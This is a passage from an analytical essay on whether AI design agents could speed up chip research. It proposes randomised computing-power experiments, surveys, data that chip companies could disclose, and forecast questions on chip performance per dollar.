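Spending shares also give a rough estimate of how much AI labour matters. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so in this example 1% more AI labour adds 0.05% to research effort, well short of the roughly 0.2% needed for acceleration. The effect would be smaller still for hardware research as a whole, which also includes work at foundries and equipment makers. However, a company may misjudge how useful AI is, and its spending shares would then give a wrong estimate.

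Dollar figures need a price index, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing one suits AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year and wages don't. Chip research has the same problem, and mask prices complicate it further.

### Faster chips for design agents

Yudkowsky's question about Intel's engineers can now be tested by experiment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests randomising computing budgets for AI research, and a chip company could do the same with its design agents. The company would randomly assign comparable blocks to agents with one, two or four times the usual computing power and measure the time to an accepted design.

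If design makes up 30% of the input to hardware research, as in the earlier illustration, each 1% of extra computing power has to speed up design by about 0.67% to reach the threshold. At that rate, a block that takes 10 weeks to design would take 6.3 weeks with twice the computing power and 4 weeks with four times as much. If the times were instead 10, 6.3 and 6.1 weeks, nearly all the gain would have come from the first doubling.

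For comparison, *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes researchers who run on their own chips. After six doublings in chip speed, they would work 64 times as fast, a 1% gain in research speed for every 1% gain in chip speed.

*ARES* (2026) already runs a test close to this. Its agents use Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, at three fixed levels of reasoning effort, to optimise 24 open-source RTL modules. The study counts the cost of the models, repeats the runs, and formally proves that each rewritten module still behaves like the original. A company running such a test would have to add larger blocks and final layouts.

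More agents and faster agents may have different effects, since extra agents can work in parallel but don't shorten a chain of dependent steps. OpenAI could test the effect of speed by running the same design agent on Jalapeño and on Nvidia's GB300, because Jalapeño responded over three times as quickly in its tests. Simulation would run at its usual speed in both cases, as it would in a real project.

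A cheaper option is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A chip company could ask its managers about doubling its AI agents, doubling its emulators and test wafers, or both. If they expected little from either change alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest that a shortage of experiments would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. Their answers could be as far off as the software developers' forecasts, so a survey is mainly useful for choosing which experiments to run.

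### Who has the data

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish, and Burtsev lists quantities that would show whether AI progress amplifies itself. Both lists were written for AI research, and the next table adapts them to chips.

| Quantity | Version for chips | Who holds it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of better AI on research | Time and quality per block with this year's model and last year's | Chip designers, EDA companies | Sellers' claims with differing baselines |
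| Share of gains passed on | AI changes that engineers accept and that still help in the finished layout | Chip designers | Isolated cases |
| Length of a cycle | Dates of first hire, first RTL, every tape-out and volume production | Chip designers, foundries | Scattered announcements |
| Research input | Yearly spending on engineers, AI, simulation and test wafers | Chip designers, foundries, equipment makers | Total research spending of listed companies |
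| Rising difficulty | Research needed for each doubling, with AI included | The same companies | Bloom and colleagues' estimates up to 2014 |
| Transfer between companies | Projects that benefit from another company's AI tools | EDA companies, Broadcom, OpenAI | Almost nothing |

When improvements transfer between companies, the companies can pass Burtsev's threshold together even if none of them passes it alone, just as chips and software can. Suppose two chip companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements at either one also contribute 0.4 to the other. Their combined number is 1.1, but they could miss the acceleration if each published accurate figures only about itself.

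Outsiders currently have to guess at most of these quantities. For their study of AI companies, Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from operations staff. They took one reported ratio of research to training computing, OpenAI's in 2024, and applied it to four companies over periods of up to a decade. Data on chip companies' use of AI are no better than these data on AI companies.

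Companies have good reasons to keep the data private. Competitors could use start dates and budgets to work out when the next chip is coming. EDA licences can forbid comparisons with named products, foundries owe their customers confidentiality, and a company that sells AI tools has little to gain from publishing a trial that found only small savings.

Companies could publish some of this data in a less sensitive form. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so nobody can calculate an elasticity from that figure, but publishing the percentage each year would reveal little about its products. An industry association could also collect project dates and spending from many companies and publish averages two years later.

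### Forecast questions

Forecasters can start before companies release any of this. Each question below has a fixed end date and a rule for missing data.

- **Will OpenAI's next chip go from first RTL to the tape-out of the version it deploys in under 12 months?** Use dates that OpenAI or SemiAnalysis publishes by the end of 2029, and cancel the question if neither does. Jalapeño will have taken up to 18 months by this measure if OpenAI deploys the second version. A yes would show faster design but wouldn't reveal anything about long-run growth.
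- **Will AI chips bought in 2029 have at least 16 times the performance per dollar of those bought in 2025?** Use Epoch AI's measure, in constant dollars and averaged over each year, and cancel the question if the series ends. Growth at the recent 49% a year would give 4.9x, while 16x means doubling every year. A yes would suggest a faster exponential or acceleration.
- **Will performance per dollar grow by a factor at least 1.5 times as large from 2027 to 2029 as from 2025 to 2027?** Use the same series, and require at least 2.2x in the first period so that recovery from a slump doesn't count. Steady growth would produce the same factor twice. A yes would be evidence of acceleration, but falling profit margins could also cause it, so forecasters should record Nvidia's gross margin alongside the result.
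- **Will engineers with a new AI model finish blocks at least 20% sooner than engineers with a model one year older?** Use the first randomised trial of at least 50 blocks that anyone publishes by the end of 2028. Unfinished blocks must count at the full time limit, and the 95% confidence interval must exclude zero. Cancel the question if nobody publishes such a trial.
- **Will the cost of a frozen set of design tasks fall by a larger factor in each successive year from 2027 to 2030?** An independent group would have to choose 100 unpublished tasks by June 2027, test the best available model every December, and score finished layouts with the same commercial tools at 2027 prices. If models complete more than 90% of the tasks at the first test, the set is too easy and the question lapses.
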